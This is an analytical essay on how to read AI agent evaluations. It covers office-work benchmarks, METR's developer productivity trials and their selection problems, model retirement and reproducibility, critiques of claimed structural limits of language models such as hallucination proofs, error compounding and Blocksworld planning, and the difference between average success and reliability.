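Scores on some tests were still very low when last reported. AA-Briefcase, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, simulates office projects that last several weeks. The agent must work from thousands of scattered files, including emails, chat threads, meeting transcripts and data exports. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on 3% of the tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met half of the requirements.

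The 3% counts only work that earned full credit, so the models may have partly finished many other tasks. The errors also changed, with weaker models missing relevant files or handing in unusable results, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that they could find only by combining several sources. These subtler errors are harder for a manager to notice because the work looks finished.

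Fable 5 also scored zero on the hardest tier of Agents' Last Exam, a test that includes tasks where agents operate a computer, according to Machine Heart's *Claude Fable 5 Scores Zero on ALE’s Hardest Tier*. As with the finance tasks in TheAgentCompany, a zero is weaker evidence if the tier has few tasks.

Both results date from around June 2026, and Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. The best Remote Labor Index score of 4.17% is also from June. Without a newer run, the 3% and the zero don't establish the state of AI in November. thezvi reports that Opus 5.5 still ranks ahead of Fable 5.2 on AA-Briefcase, but that ranking uses Elo scores, which compare models with one another, so a model can climb it without completing more tasks in full.

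Scores on the Legal Agent Benchmark have risen much less than those on the Remote Labor Index. The best Claude score went from 6.4% to 7.2% with Fable 5.2, and GPT-6 Astra scores 8.6%. These are among the strongest models available in November 2026, so a failure rate above 90% on that test is still current.

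## When a study cannot simply be run again

Scale AI can test every new agent on the same 240 projects. A study of people working with AI is harder to repeat, because people change how they work as models improve, and some no longer want to take part under the original terms. METR had this problem when it repeated its trial of software developers.

### The first trial, in early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen developers listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, from open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR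 paid the developers $150 an hour.

Across 246 tasks averaging two hours each, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. The simple ratio of average times gives a 34% slowdown, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, and the 19% estimate adjusts for that.

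Becker and colleagues limited their finding to the setting they studied. They linked the slowdown partly to how well the developers knew their projects and to the projects' size, which averaged more than a million lines of code. They also wrote that the result did not imply that future models would fail to speed up developers in the same setting.

METR measures the change in task time:

change = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

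A positive figure means tasks took longer with AI, and a negative figure means they took less time. A task that takes ten hours without AI takes 11.9 hours at +19% and 8.2 hours at −18%.

The sign of these results has confused people. Domenic Denicola, who took part in the first trial, gives its interval as −40% to −2%, because he counts a slowdown as negative. METR describes one result of its second trial as "a speedup of -18%", which a reader could take for a slowdown. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, says the second trial left the estimate for the original developers "essentially unchanged", apparently because the reviewers read −18% as another slowdown. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, describes posts that made the opposite mistake and claimed METR had found an 18% productivity boost.

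### The second trial, from August 2025

METR (2026) started the second trial in August 2025 to find out how newer tools had changed the result. It again flipped a coin for each task, but it cut the pay to $50 an hour. The 57 developers worked on more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Period | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
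| 10 of those 16, in the second trial | From August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | From August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero, so either result could arise even if AI made no difference. Chance is less likely to explain the change between the trials. If the trials are treated as separate samples, the +19% and the −18% are about 2.3 standard errors apart, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 40. But the intervals do not account for developers and tasks that never entered the trial.

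The trial can measure AI's effect only on tasks that a developer is willing to do either way, since the coin may rule out AI. By late 2025 fewer developers were willing, and the trial lost or distorted data at four stages:

1. **Joining.** More developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. They are probably the ones who expect the most from it.
2. **Choosing tasks.** Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.
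3. **Finishing tasks.** Some developers were less likely to complete a task if the coin ruled out AI. One completed none of those tasks.
4. **Timing.** Developers who used agents often worked on something else while they waited, and some found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI, and AI halves the time on five of them and makes no difference to the rest. Using AI on all ten would cut the total time by 25%. If the developer keeps four of the five tasks that AI speeds up out of the study, the saving on the remaining six is only 8%. As AI improves, developers may keep more tasks out, so the measured saving can stay flat or shrink while the real one grows.

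The timing problem could distort the result in either direction. AI looks slower than it is if developers count the time they spend waiting for an agent, and faster if they forget the minutes they spend checking on it. The pay cut probably added to the refusals, although METR believes developers refused mainly because they expected more from AI.

### How much the second trial can show

METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on AI's effect, and that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) is more confident that the speedup grew. It says the data suggest a "material acceleration" from newer models, but it also calls the method "now unreliable".

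Skeptics have a fair objection to the lower bound, because METR relies partly on what developers said, and developers in the first trial misjudged AI's effect by about 40 percentage points. People may also refuse to work without AI because it makes the work easier, and some developers in the first trial said that using AI took less effort even though they were slower with it. If developers were wrong about which tasks AI would speed up, withholding those tasks would not hide much time saved.

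In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found some sign that the developers were right. AI reduced completion time by 12% on tasks where they had predicted it would save at least an hour, and by 5% on the other tasks. This is only a hint, since TFD gives no uncertainty intervals and chose the one-hour threshold partly because it produced a larger difference.

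TFD also made a rough estimate of what the trial had missed. Across all the data, AI reduced task time by 6%. If half of the tasks and developers were missing, and the missing ones resembled those with the largest savings, the figure would be 20%. Half is generous, because METR thinks the problem affected only a minority of developers and tasks. But the figure could still be above 20%, because AI might have saved a larger share of the time on the missing tasks than on any in the data. The developer who avoided the 20-hour tasks expected AI to save 90% of the time on them.

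The finding that AI slows developers came from 16 people who knew their large projects well and used tools from early 2025, so it is not a current fact. The claim that AI now speeds developers up by 18% is no better supported. That estimate comes from ten people, has an interval from a 38% saving to a 9% loss, leaves out the missing tasks, and concerns tools from late 2025.

### What METR has measured since

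METR's later results come from other methods. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. METR separates speed from value because people may use AI for quick extra tasks of little value.

METR doubts that the gains are as large as people reported. Its own staff, who know how far developers misjudged AI in the first trial, gave lower estimates of value than any other group. Respondents also put the gain in value in March 2025 at 1.3 times, although developers in the first trial were working more slowly with AI at about that time. The two groups did different work, so the results do not strictly conflict. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and they may mostly be people with strong views about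 AI.

In July 2026 METR tried a measure that needs no volunteers, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. It gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which volunteers have competed since 2024. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% of improvement. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 improved the speed by about 1% and 1.5%, and two older models made no real progress. METR can repeat this test on new models, but it covers one unusual task, and METR calls its estimate of the human cost very uncertain.

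On 5 November 2026 METR published a report on Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* gives the main estimate, that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but considers that share very uncertain. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

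The report covers the progress of one company with access to unreleased models, so it doesn't show how long developers elsewhere take to fix a bug. Outsiders also can't check much of it, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. *Notes*, METR's list of shorter research updates, included no third developer trial as of 16 November 2026, but METR publishes its main research separately.

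METR has suggested several ways to repair the trial, each with a drawback. Shorter trials with higher pay would make developers more willing to accept work without AI, but would cost more per hour. If METR assigned the tasks, developers could not hold any back, but they would no longer be doing work they had chosen. METR could also have each developer use AI for everything or for nothing. This would remove the reason to hold back tasks, but even more developers might refuse to join.

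### When the tested model is no longer available

Even with willing developers, METR could not repeat the first trial with the original tools, because Anthropic has retired the models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was retired on 28 October 2025 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 19 February 2026, according to *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026). A new trial in which some developers used the old models could separate the effect of newer models from the effect of different participants and lower pay, but METR can no longer run one through Anthropic.

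Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also the model behind the 24.0% score on TheAgentCompany, and it simulated the agent's colleagues in every run. Unless another service still hosts it, nobody outside Anthropic can check whether a better harness would have let it complete some of the 133 tasks it failed, or test a 2026 agent with the original colleagues. GPT-5, which scored 1.67% on the Remote Labor Index, is due to retire on 11 December 2026. After that, the testers cannot rerun it with the critic and the longer time limits.

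Wolfrath and colleagues looked at how often this affects biomedical research. They compared publication dates with model retirement dates for 8,931 mentions of the 50 most used models in abstracts published from January 2022 to March 2026. For 41.6% of these mentions, the developer had already retired the model or was due to do so within two years of publication. Of the 172 papers that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 57 came out after its retirement. The overall share will probably rise, since OpenAI had not yet set a retirement date for GPT-4o, the second most used model.

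Model withdrawal is only one reason a study cannot be repeated. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, tried to rerun 18 software-engineering studies that used OpenAI models and seemed to come with complete code and data. Only five ran, and none fully reproduced the published results. Incomplete files affected six of the 18 studies, software version problems six, and withdrawn models five. One team had done most of its work on code-davinci-002, which OpenAI had since withdrawn, so Angermeir and colleagues could not repeat those experiments.

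In another of these studies, GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9% of Python programs into other programming languages. In 15 repeats, the typical result was about 52%, so the failure rate was about 48% rather than 20%. The original researchers had not named the exact version of GPT-4, so it is hard to tell whether the version or something else in the setup explains the gap.

Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, recommend that studies of commercial models include at least one open-source model, and that researchers archive their prompts and sample logs. An open model is often weaker than the best commercial models, so it cannot stand in for them, but researchers can keep a copy indefinitely. If the same copy scores higher in a later rerun, something other than the model must have changed.

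### When people have to do the grading

Some tests can be rerun in principle, but having people judge the results costs too much to repeat for every new model. On the Remote Labor Index, three reviewers judge each of the 240 projects, so one agent needs 720 judgements, many of them on videos or 3D models. Scale AI considers this too slow and expensive for frequent tests, while the top model on the ECI has changed about every seven weeks. The Center for AI Safety's AI judge was meant to solve this problem, but it more than doubled the scores of the newest models.

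Automatic tests are easy to rerun, but they can miss problems that people would object to. METR found that software maintainers would reject about half of recent agents' code changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Rerunning only the tests on a newer model would show whether more of its changes pass, but not how many the maintainers would accept.

Trials with human participants cost even more to repeat. The first developer trial took about 490 hours of work, or roughly $74,000 in pay alone. METR expects such trials to become more expensive as working without AI takes more effort.

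Grading a random sample would be a cheaper way to check whether an old failure rate still holds. Reviewing 60 of the 240 projects would take 180 judgements per agent. An agent that passed 25 of the 60 would score 42%, with a 95% interval of about 30% to 54%. That interval is too wide to rank similar models, but it would show that a score of 2.5% is out of date.

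## Test the claim that a failure is built into the technology

Some skeptics say that nobody needs to rerun an old study, because the failure it found is a structural limit, meaning that it follows from how language models work and newer models of the same kind will share it. If they are right, a study from 2024 still describes the agents of 2026.

Skeptics argue in four ways that a failure is built into the technology. Some offer mathematical proofs that models cannot do certain tasks. Others argue that small errors add up over a long task until failure is almost certain. Many point to planning and reasoning puzzles that models get wrong, and some name an ability that models lack altogether, such as learning on the job. A new model cannot overturn a proof, so its force depends on its assumptions. The other three arguments depend on how models behave, which can change.

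### What the impossibility proofs establish

In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) base their argument on how much computation a model does. If a prompt has N tokens and the model represents each one as a list of d numbers, comparing every token with every other takes roughly N² × d operations, however hard the question is. They measured a small Llama model, which ran exactly 109,243,372,873 operations on any 17-token prompt.

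Some tasks need more steps than that. Multiplying two n × n matrices the ordinary way takes about n³ steps, and Hartmanis and Stearns proved in 1965 that a computer can solve some problems only if it gets more time. Sikka and Sikka conclude that a model or agent "will unavoidably hallucinate" when its prompt contains a task that needs n³ steps or more. They add that agents cannot reliably check each other's work on such tasks, because checking can take as much computation as doing the task.

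The 1965 theorem is sound, but N² × d is the amount of computation for a single token. Sikka and Sikka write that the model does a calculation of this size for each token, so a model that writes thousands of tokens before answering does far more computation. A processor also does very little in one instruction, but it can multiply large matrices by running many instructions.

Even for a single token, the limit affects only large tasks of this type. Sikka and Sikka take n to be smaller than N, so n³ can exceed N² × d only if n is larger than d, which is in the thousands in today's models. Tasks whose computation grows exponentially reach the limit at much smaller sizes. For example, comparing every possible route between 20 cities requires checking about 10^17 routes.

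Sikka and Sikka say that "intuitively" they don't believe reasoning models escape the limit, partly because token budgets are too small. Token budgets are a real constraint, but whether they are too small depends on the size of the task. Multiplying two 10 × 10 matrices takes 1,000 multiplications, or about 10,000 tokens if the model spends ten on each, which is well within current budgets. Two 100 × 100 matrices would take ten million tokens, but an agent that can run code avoids the problem with a one-line program. Sikka and Sikka accept that several models working together can do more than one model can, and they mention composite systems as a remedy. That concession undermines their claim about agents, because agents have tools by definition.

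Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, prove more generally that no model can learn every set of correct answers that a computer could calculate. They count any mismatch between a model's answers and such a set as a hallucination. Proofs of this kind often use a diagonal argument, which lists all possible models and chooses correct answers that differ from the first model's answer to question one, the second model's answer to question two, and so on. Every model is then wrong on at least one question, but the argument gives no error rate, and people may never ask those questions.

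*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the proof to argue that models cannot eliminate their own hallucinations, and that outside aids such as document search and human review are therefore indispensable. These aids reduce errors in practice, but the theorem still applies, because a model with a search engine is still a computer program. The theorem therefore covers all software, including software that does its job well, so it cannot explain why agents fail at a particular kind of office work.

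The same is true of a theorem in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), which guarantees infinitely many failures on undecidable problems, such as whether an arbitrary program will ever stop running. No program can answer every question of this kind correctly, though one that is allowed to reply "I don't know" can avoid giving false answers. Tools do help with another limit in the paper. A model of finite size cannot store an unlimited number of unrelated facts, but an agent can look up a fact, such as a stranger's birthday, instead of storing it.

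For anyone using an agent, the error rate matters more than whether errors can ever reach zero. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts the impossibility result but argues that enough good training data can make hallucinations extremely rare. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies a formal game in which an algorithm sees examples from an unknown language and must produce new valid strings. For some collections of languages, an adversary can make any algorithm wrong every time, so the theory does not guarantee a low rate. However, the adversary's choices may not resemble a client's requests.

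In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) discusses a limit that is closer to everyday work. He argues that every task has a reliability ceiling, set by how much of the right answer anyone could work out from the information given. More context can raise the ceiling, but not to perfect reliability if the request is ambiguous. A human freelancer asked to "make the logo friendlier" faces the same difficulty, so a low ceiling would not by itself show that people do better than agents.

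### How small errors add up over a long task

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, aims his argument at autoregressive models, which write one token at a time and base each token on the ones before it. The Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always make mistakes") reproduces his explanation. If e is the probability that a token takes the text outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

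(1 − e)^n

which shrinks exponentially as n grows. LeCun accepts that training can make e smaller but says it cannot remove the problem, and he wants researchers to build models that are not autoregressive. According to PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*, he told an audience at New York University that language models "cannot be made factual, non-toxic, etc."

The forum post *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* quotes a supporter's summary of the argument that predicting the next token extremely well does not mean a model can write texts of any length. The model's predictions depend on the text so far, and in a long answer the model has written most of that text itself.

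People apply the same formula to agents by counting steps instead of tokens. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without an error about 37% of the time, since 0.99^100 is about 0.37. If the agent catches and repairs nine errors in ten, only 0.1% of steps leave an uncorrected error, and it completes 100 steps without one about 90% of the time.

| Number of steps | No errors repaired | Nine in ten repaired |
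|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

With repair, the agent's chance of success still declines, but the agent can work ten times as long before reaching the same chance of failure. The argument that agents fail at long tasks therefore holds only if they cannot catch most of their errors.

It also assumes that errors are independent. Suppose 1% of steps still go wrong, but all the errors fall in one task out of ten, where the agent misunderstands the request and gets 10% of the steps wrong. The other nine tasks succeed, so the agent completes about 90% of its 100-step tasks without correcting any errors. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

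LeCun's definition can be read as allowing for repair, because a model may still reach a correct answer after a mistake it can correct. On that reading, e counts only errors that nobody can undo, and the dispute is about how large e is and whether it stays the same as the text grows. Miranda (2026) makes a similar point in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepting the algebra but asking whether trained models that work with a checker really make independent, unrecoverable errors.

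Some long results are hard to reconcile with a large error rate e. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) report in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* that GPT-5 wrote a valid plan of 1,729 steps for a puzzle about moving lift passengers. If each step independently had a 1% chance of a fatal error, the chance of such a plan would be about one in 35 million. An even chance would require an error rate of about 0.04%. This was the longest plan in their tests and its steps are repetitive, so it doesn't give the rate for freelance video editing, but it shows that the rate can be far below 1%.

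Repair works only if the error is detected. Kambhampati's group, whose planning studies appear below, found that GPT-4 was no better at checking solutions to a puzzle like map colouring than at producing them. Letting it criticise its own answers made the results worse, because it rejected correct ones. An outside program that checks the answer does not have this weakness. The critic that the Center for AI Safety added to the Remote Labor Index attempts repair without such a program, so it may miss faults that a client would see.

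### Blocksworld, from GPT-4 to 2026

Blocksworld is a puzzle in which a planner must rearrange stacks of lettered blocks, moving one at a time and only from the top of a stack. Mystery Blocksworld is a disguised version with the same rules but different words, so that "pick up" becomes "attack". A conventional planning program does equally well on both because the names don't affect how it works.

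*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argued that autoregressive language models cannot plan, or check plans, by themselves. Kambhampati and colleagues thought the models retrieve something similar from their training text instead of working out a plan. Results on the disguised version supported this, since changing the words should not matter to a system that reasons from the rules. The researchers also found that neither the choice of model nor extra training on plans made much difference. They proposed letting the model suggest plans and having a reliable outside program check them.

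Seven months later, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, on the same 600 problems. Corrêa and colleagues later used far harder problems and have since updated their results with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| System | Problems | Plain | Disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 600, with 3 to 5 blocks | 35% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Same 600 | 55% | 0% |
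| o1-preview | Same 600 | 98% | 53% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45, with up to 477 blocks | 7% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | Same 45 | 47% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Same 45 | 76% | 69% |
| Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner | Same 45 | 64% | 64% |

The evidence for the original claim was good for the models of early 2024. The same researchers showed that o1-preview had broken the pattern, but they did not call the problem solved. On 110 larger puzzles, o1-preview solved only 24%. Of the puzzles with no solution, it recognised 27% as unsolvable and wrote a full, impossible plan for 54%. The conventional planner Fast Downward solved all 600 original problems in about a quarter of a second each, with a guarantee of correctness, while o1-preview took 40 seconds per problem and cost $42 per 100 problems.

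The failure on larger puzzles did not last either. Corrêa and colleagues tested models and planners on eight types of puzzle, with 45 new problems of each type. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 without tools, and the planner Scorpion Maidu solved 234. GPT-3.5 had solved none. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 when every name was replaced by a random string. It did much worse than the planners on some types, such as a puzzle about planetary rovers, where it solved 16 of 45 and the best planner solved 34. Corrêa and colleagues stress that the planners ran on a single processor core, while the models need huge computing clusters.

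Familiarity explains some of this success. Gemini's reasoning shows that it often recognised Blocksworld and three other puzzles from their structure, even with every name replaced. On the four types it did not recognise, though, it solved only seven fewer problems in total when the names changed. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) reports that QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, also identified one random-string disguise as Blocksworld and solved it with a much shorter chain of reasoning. On the other disguises its accuracy ranged from 5% to 47%, compared with 96% on the plain puzzle. It did worst when the new words suggested a coherent story, such as planting and harvesting. The choice of words still affects such models more than it would affect a pure reasoner.

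Kambhampati's group treats o1 as a new kind of system, a "large reasoning model", so the group's claim about earlier language models can stand. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) describes reasoning models as much better but still fallible generators of plans, which is a fair description of what the group had tested. But the reasoning model QwQ also writes one token at a time, and when Kharlapenko and colleagues fed its reasoning to the ordinary model it came from, the ordinary model adapted its internal representation of the puzzle in much the same way. They conclude that language models in general have this ability and that reasoning models write the long chains of thought needed to use it. A limit that disappears when a model writes more before answering is a poor candidate for a limit of the architecture, at least for anyone deciding whether to trust the next product.

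The outside-checker remedy has also held up, though not for every model. *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026) had models translate disguised Blocksworld into a logic program for a solver, whose answer depends on the accuracy of the translation. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 66.3% to 96.7%. But o4-mini scored 72.7% with the solver, below the 81% that Wizwand's *Planning on Mystery Blocksworld* lists without it.

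Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, report that Gemini 3 Pro produced the shortest possible plan for Blocksworld problems that split into separate parts and had more than 100 target blocks. The researchers work at Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. When they put two target blocks in each tower, the model still solved about 58% of the problems, but the share solved by the shortest plan fell from 21% to 10%. In a disguised version, failures began at around 90 target blocks and became constant after 150. So the models still fail beyond some size, but that size has grown from a handful of blocks to around a hundred or more.

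Papers can keep repeating a claim after its evidence is out of date. *Search, Fail, Recover* (July 2026) still cites the 2023 and 2024 studies for the statement that standard models fail on "instances beyond a few blocks". GPT-4.1's 7% on the harder problems supports that statement for models that do not reason at length, but it is wrong as a description of current AI.

### Apple's puzzles and the replies

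In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step: the Tower of Hanoi, a checker-swapping game, a river crossing and a version of Blocksworld. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The researchers examined 25 attempts per model at each size, with a budget of up to 64,000 tokens for Claude and DeepSeek.

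Shojaee and colleagues found that ordinary models did as well as reasoning models on the easiest puzzles, reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both solved none of the hardest. Near the difficulty where they failed completely, the reasoning models used fewer reasoning tokens, although they had tokens left. Giving them the solution method did not help. The researchers concluded that reasoning models fail at a higher difficulty but meet "the same fundamental limitations" as ordinary models.

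*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) answers that the experiment partly measured how much the models could write. Moving n disks in the Tower of Hanoi takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, and the models had to list them all. At roughly ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the 4,095 moves for 12 disks but not the 8,191 for 13. The paper also objects that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, because under the rules a boat for three cannot get six or more pairs of people across. Any model given one of those puzzles would fail. The acknowledgements credit Claude Opus with most of the writing, which does not affect the arithmetic.

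The objections account for some of the failures but not all. Output limits cannot explain a collapse at ten disks, because the solution takes only 1,023 moves. Shojaee and colleagues also report that the models stopped well short of their token limits. The comment suggests that the models anticipated running out of room, which is possible but hard to confirm from the results. Small errors could produce something like a collapse without any change in how the model reasons, since a model that got 99.9% of its moves right and never corrected a mistake would finish ten disks only 36% of the time.

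Later tests of similar puzzles had mixed results. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) found that models now succeed on standard planning tasks but still fail on problems with many interacting constraints. On Sokoban, a game of pushing boxes through a warehouse, GPT-5 succeeded 34% of the time, or 40% with the researchers' additional agents. In *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (October 2026), GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 solved every one of the main boards without tools, but when asked for the shortest solution, they used 8 to 13 moves too many on average. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and older model, solved 58%. Giving these models Apple's own puzzles, without the unsolvable river crossings, would test the original claim more directly.

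*Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) found that models succeeded less often on problems they had spent longer on, and concluded that extra thinking time is unlikely to overcome their core limitations. But harder problems both take longer and produce more failures, so this pattern alone doesn't prove that extra time on the same problem is useless. The finding that models are inefficient is more robust, since ordinary programs solved the problems 10,000 to 350,000 times faster.

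### Abilities that models seem to lack

Other skeptics compare AI with a competent worker. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that agents lack continual learning, and that you cannot tell them something once and expect them to remember it. He expected the remaining problems to take about a decade to solve, so he was describing a long delay rather than a permanent limit. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that language models lack a dependable internal model of the world. According to The Decoder, LeCun similarly thinks that language models do not fundamentally understand the physical world.

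It is hard to find a measurement of these claims that both sides accept. The closest existing test of learning in an unfamiliar situation is ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes the games as combining novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation, which real tasks also demand of agents. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the Standard harness and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, so this ability has improved quickly. But the games are short, so they don't test whether an agent can remember what it learns for months, as an employee is expected to remember a client's preferences.

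A direct test would give an agent similar work for several weeks, correct it as a manager would, and count how often it repeated a corrected mistake. The skeptic would also have to say whether written notes count as memory, since a model whose weights are fixed after training can still consult a file of past corrections. If notes count, the claim is about how well agents use them, which can improve with the harness. If they don't, the claim may be true of most current products without predicting that they will fail at the job.

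*MindTopo* (2026) asks models questions about spatial structure in the physical world, then gives them tasks that require acting on that understanding. On the easy action tasks, Astra succeeded 82% of the time, while people almost always succeeded. Every model scored lower on acting than on answering, but the gap has narrowed in the newest models. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol kept more than 80% of their answering score when they had to act, compared with 43% for GPT-5.5 and 22% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

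Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the conventional planners in Corrêa and colleagues' tests, so its weak result here suggests that planning in a formal notation and planning in space are different skills. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) also found evidence of two separate planning abilities, although in small open models. A claim that models can or can't plan is too vague to be true or false unless it specifies the kind of planning.

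### Three questions for skeptics and proponents

A reader can judge a claim that a limit will last by checking whether it specifies a quantity, whether it predicts that this quantity will stay the same in newer models, and what result would refute it.

| Claim | Quantity | Can newer models change it? | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models cannot plan by themselves (Kambhampati and colleagues) | Share of correct plans | No, for autoregressive models | High scores on plain and disguised puzzles without outside help |
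| Reasoning collapses beyond some complexity (Shojaee and colleagues) | Accuracy at each puzzle size | They only delay the collapse | Unclear, unless the claim gives a size |
| Errors compound (LeCun) | Error rate per token | Yes, but never to zero | Nothing, unless the claim gives a length and a success rate |
| Agents fail at tasks above a certain complexity (Sikka and Sikka) | Steps the task needs | No | Unclear, because a correct answer may count as an accident |
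| Each task has a reliability ceiling (Majumdar) | Ceiling for the task | No | A model that reliably beats a ceiling estimated beforehand |

Kambhampati and colleagues' claim did well on these questions, so later results could count against it. Sikka and Sikka's claim is harder to test. They write that a model may "accidentally be correct" on a task that is too complex for it, and they count such answers as hallucinations, so no number of correct answers could disprove the claim. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) presents hallucination as a boundary between language and the world, and gives no rate that a new model could raise or lower. Its claim may be worth discussing as philosophy, but an employer cannot use it to estimate how often an agent will invent a source.

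A skeptic can usually make a vague claim testable by adding numbers. For example, "errors compound" can become "no autoregressive model will complete 1,000-step office tasks more than half the time, even with a checker". If the claim still holds after several generations of models, it deserves more trust.

Proponents often call a failure temporary without making a testable prediction either. In the debate with LeCun that The Decoder describes, the physicist Adam Brown of Google DeepMind said he saw no sign of saturation and expected the curve to keep rising with more data and computing power. He noted that models solve Math Olympiad problems that weren't in their training data. This is evidence of progress in mathematics, but his prediction has no date or score, so a plateau in 2027 could still be called a pause.

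To answer the same questions about a current failure, a proponent would need to make a prediction such as "by the end of 2027, the best agent will fully complete half the tasks on the Legal Agent Benchmark". The best reported score is 8.6%, and if it were still near 10% at that date, the proponent would be wrong. Phan and colleagues came closer to this standard when they wrote that models could plausibly pass 50% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025.

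Proponents should also explain why they expect later models to overcome the next failure, as they did with Blocksworld. A program can check a Blocksworld plan instantly, so developers can generate any number of problems and train a model on its correct solutions. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's large improvement probably came from its training on problems that require reasoning. No program can decide whether a contract protects the client or a video meets the brief. Agents have still improved at freelance projects, so an automatic checker is not essential, but a proponent who relies only on the planning results is generalizing from one of the easiest cases.

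## Separate average success from reliability

Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, but agents hand in each project only once, so the score doesn't show whether it would complete the same projects again. If it always succeeded on the same 99 projects and always failed on the other 141, a client could learn which jobs to give it. If it instead had a 41% chance on every project, the client would have to check all of them.

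METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every run for about a third of the tasks, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

So the skeptics' practical point can hold even as average success rises. Suppose a job takes a person one hour, checking the agent's version takes c hours, and the person redoes the job whenever the agent fails. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the expected time is c + (1 − p) hours, so using the agent saves time only if p is greater than c. At a 41% success rate, using the agent saves about 15 minutes if checking takes 10 minutes, but adds about 5 minutes if checking takes 30. A higher average makes more jobs worth handing over, but the person still has to check every result. Letting the agent work unchecked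 is safe only if its failures are very rare, or if users can predict them and they do little damage.
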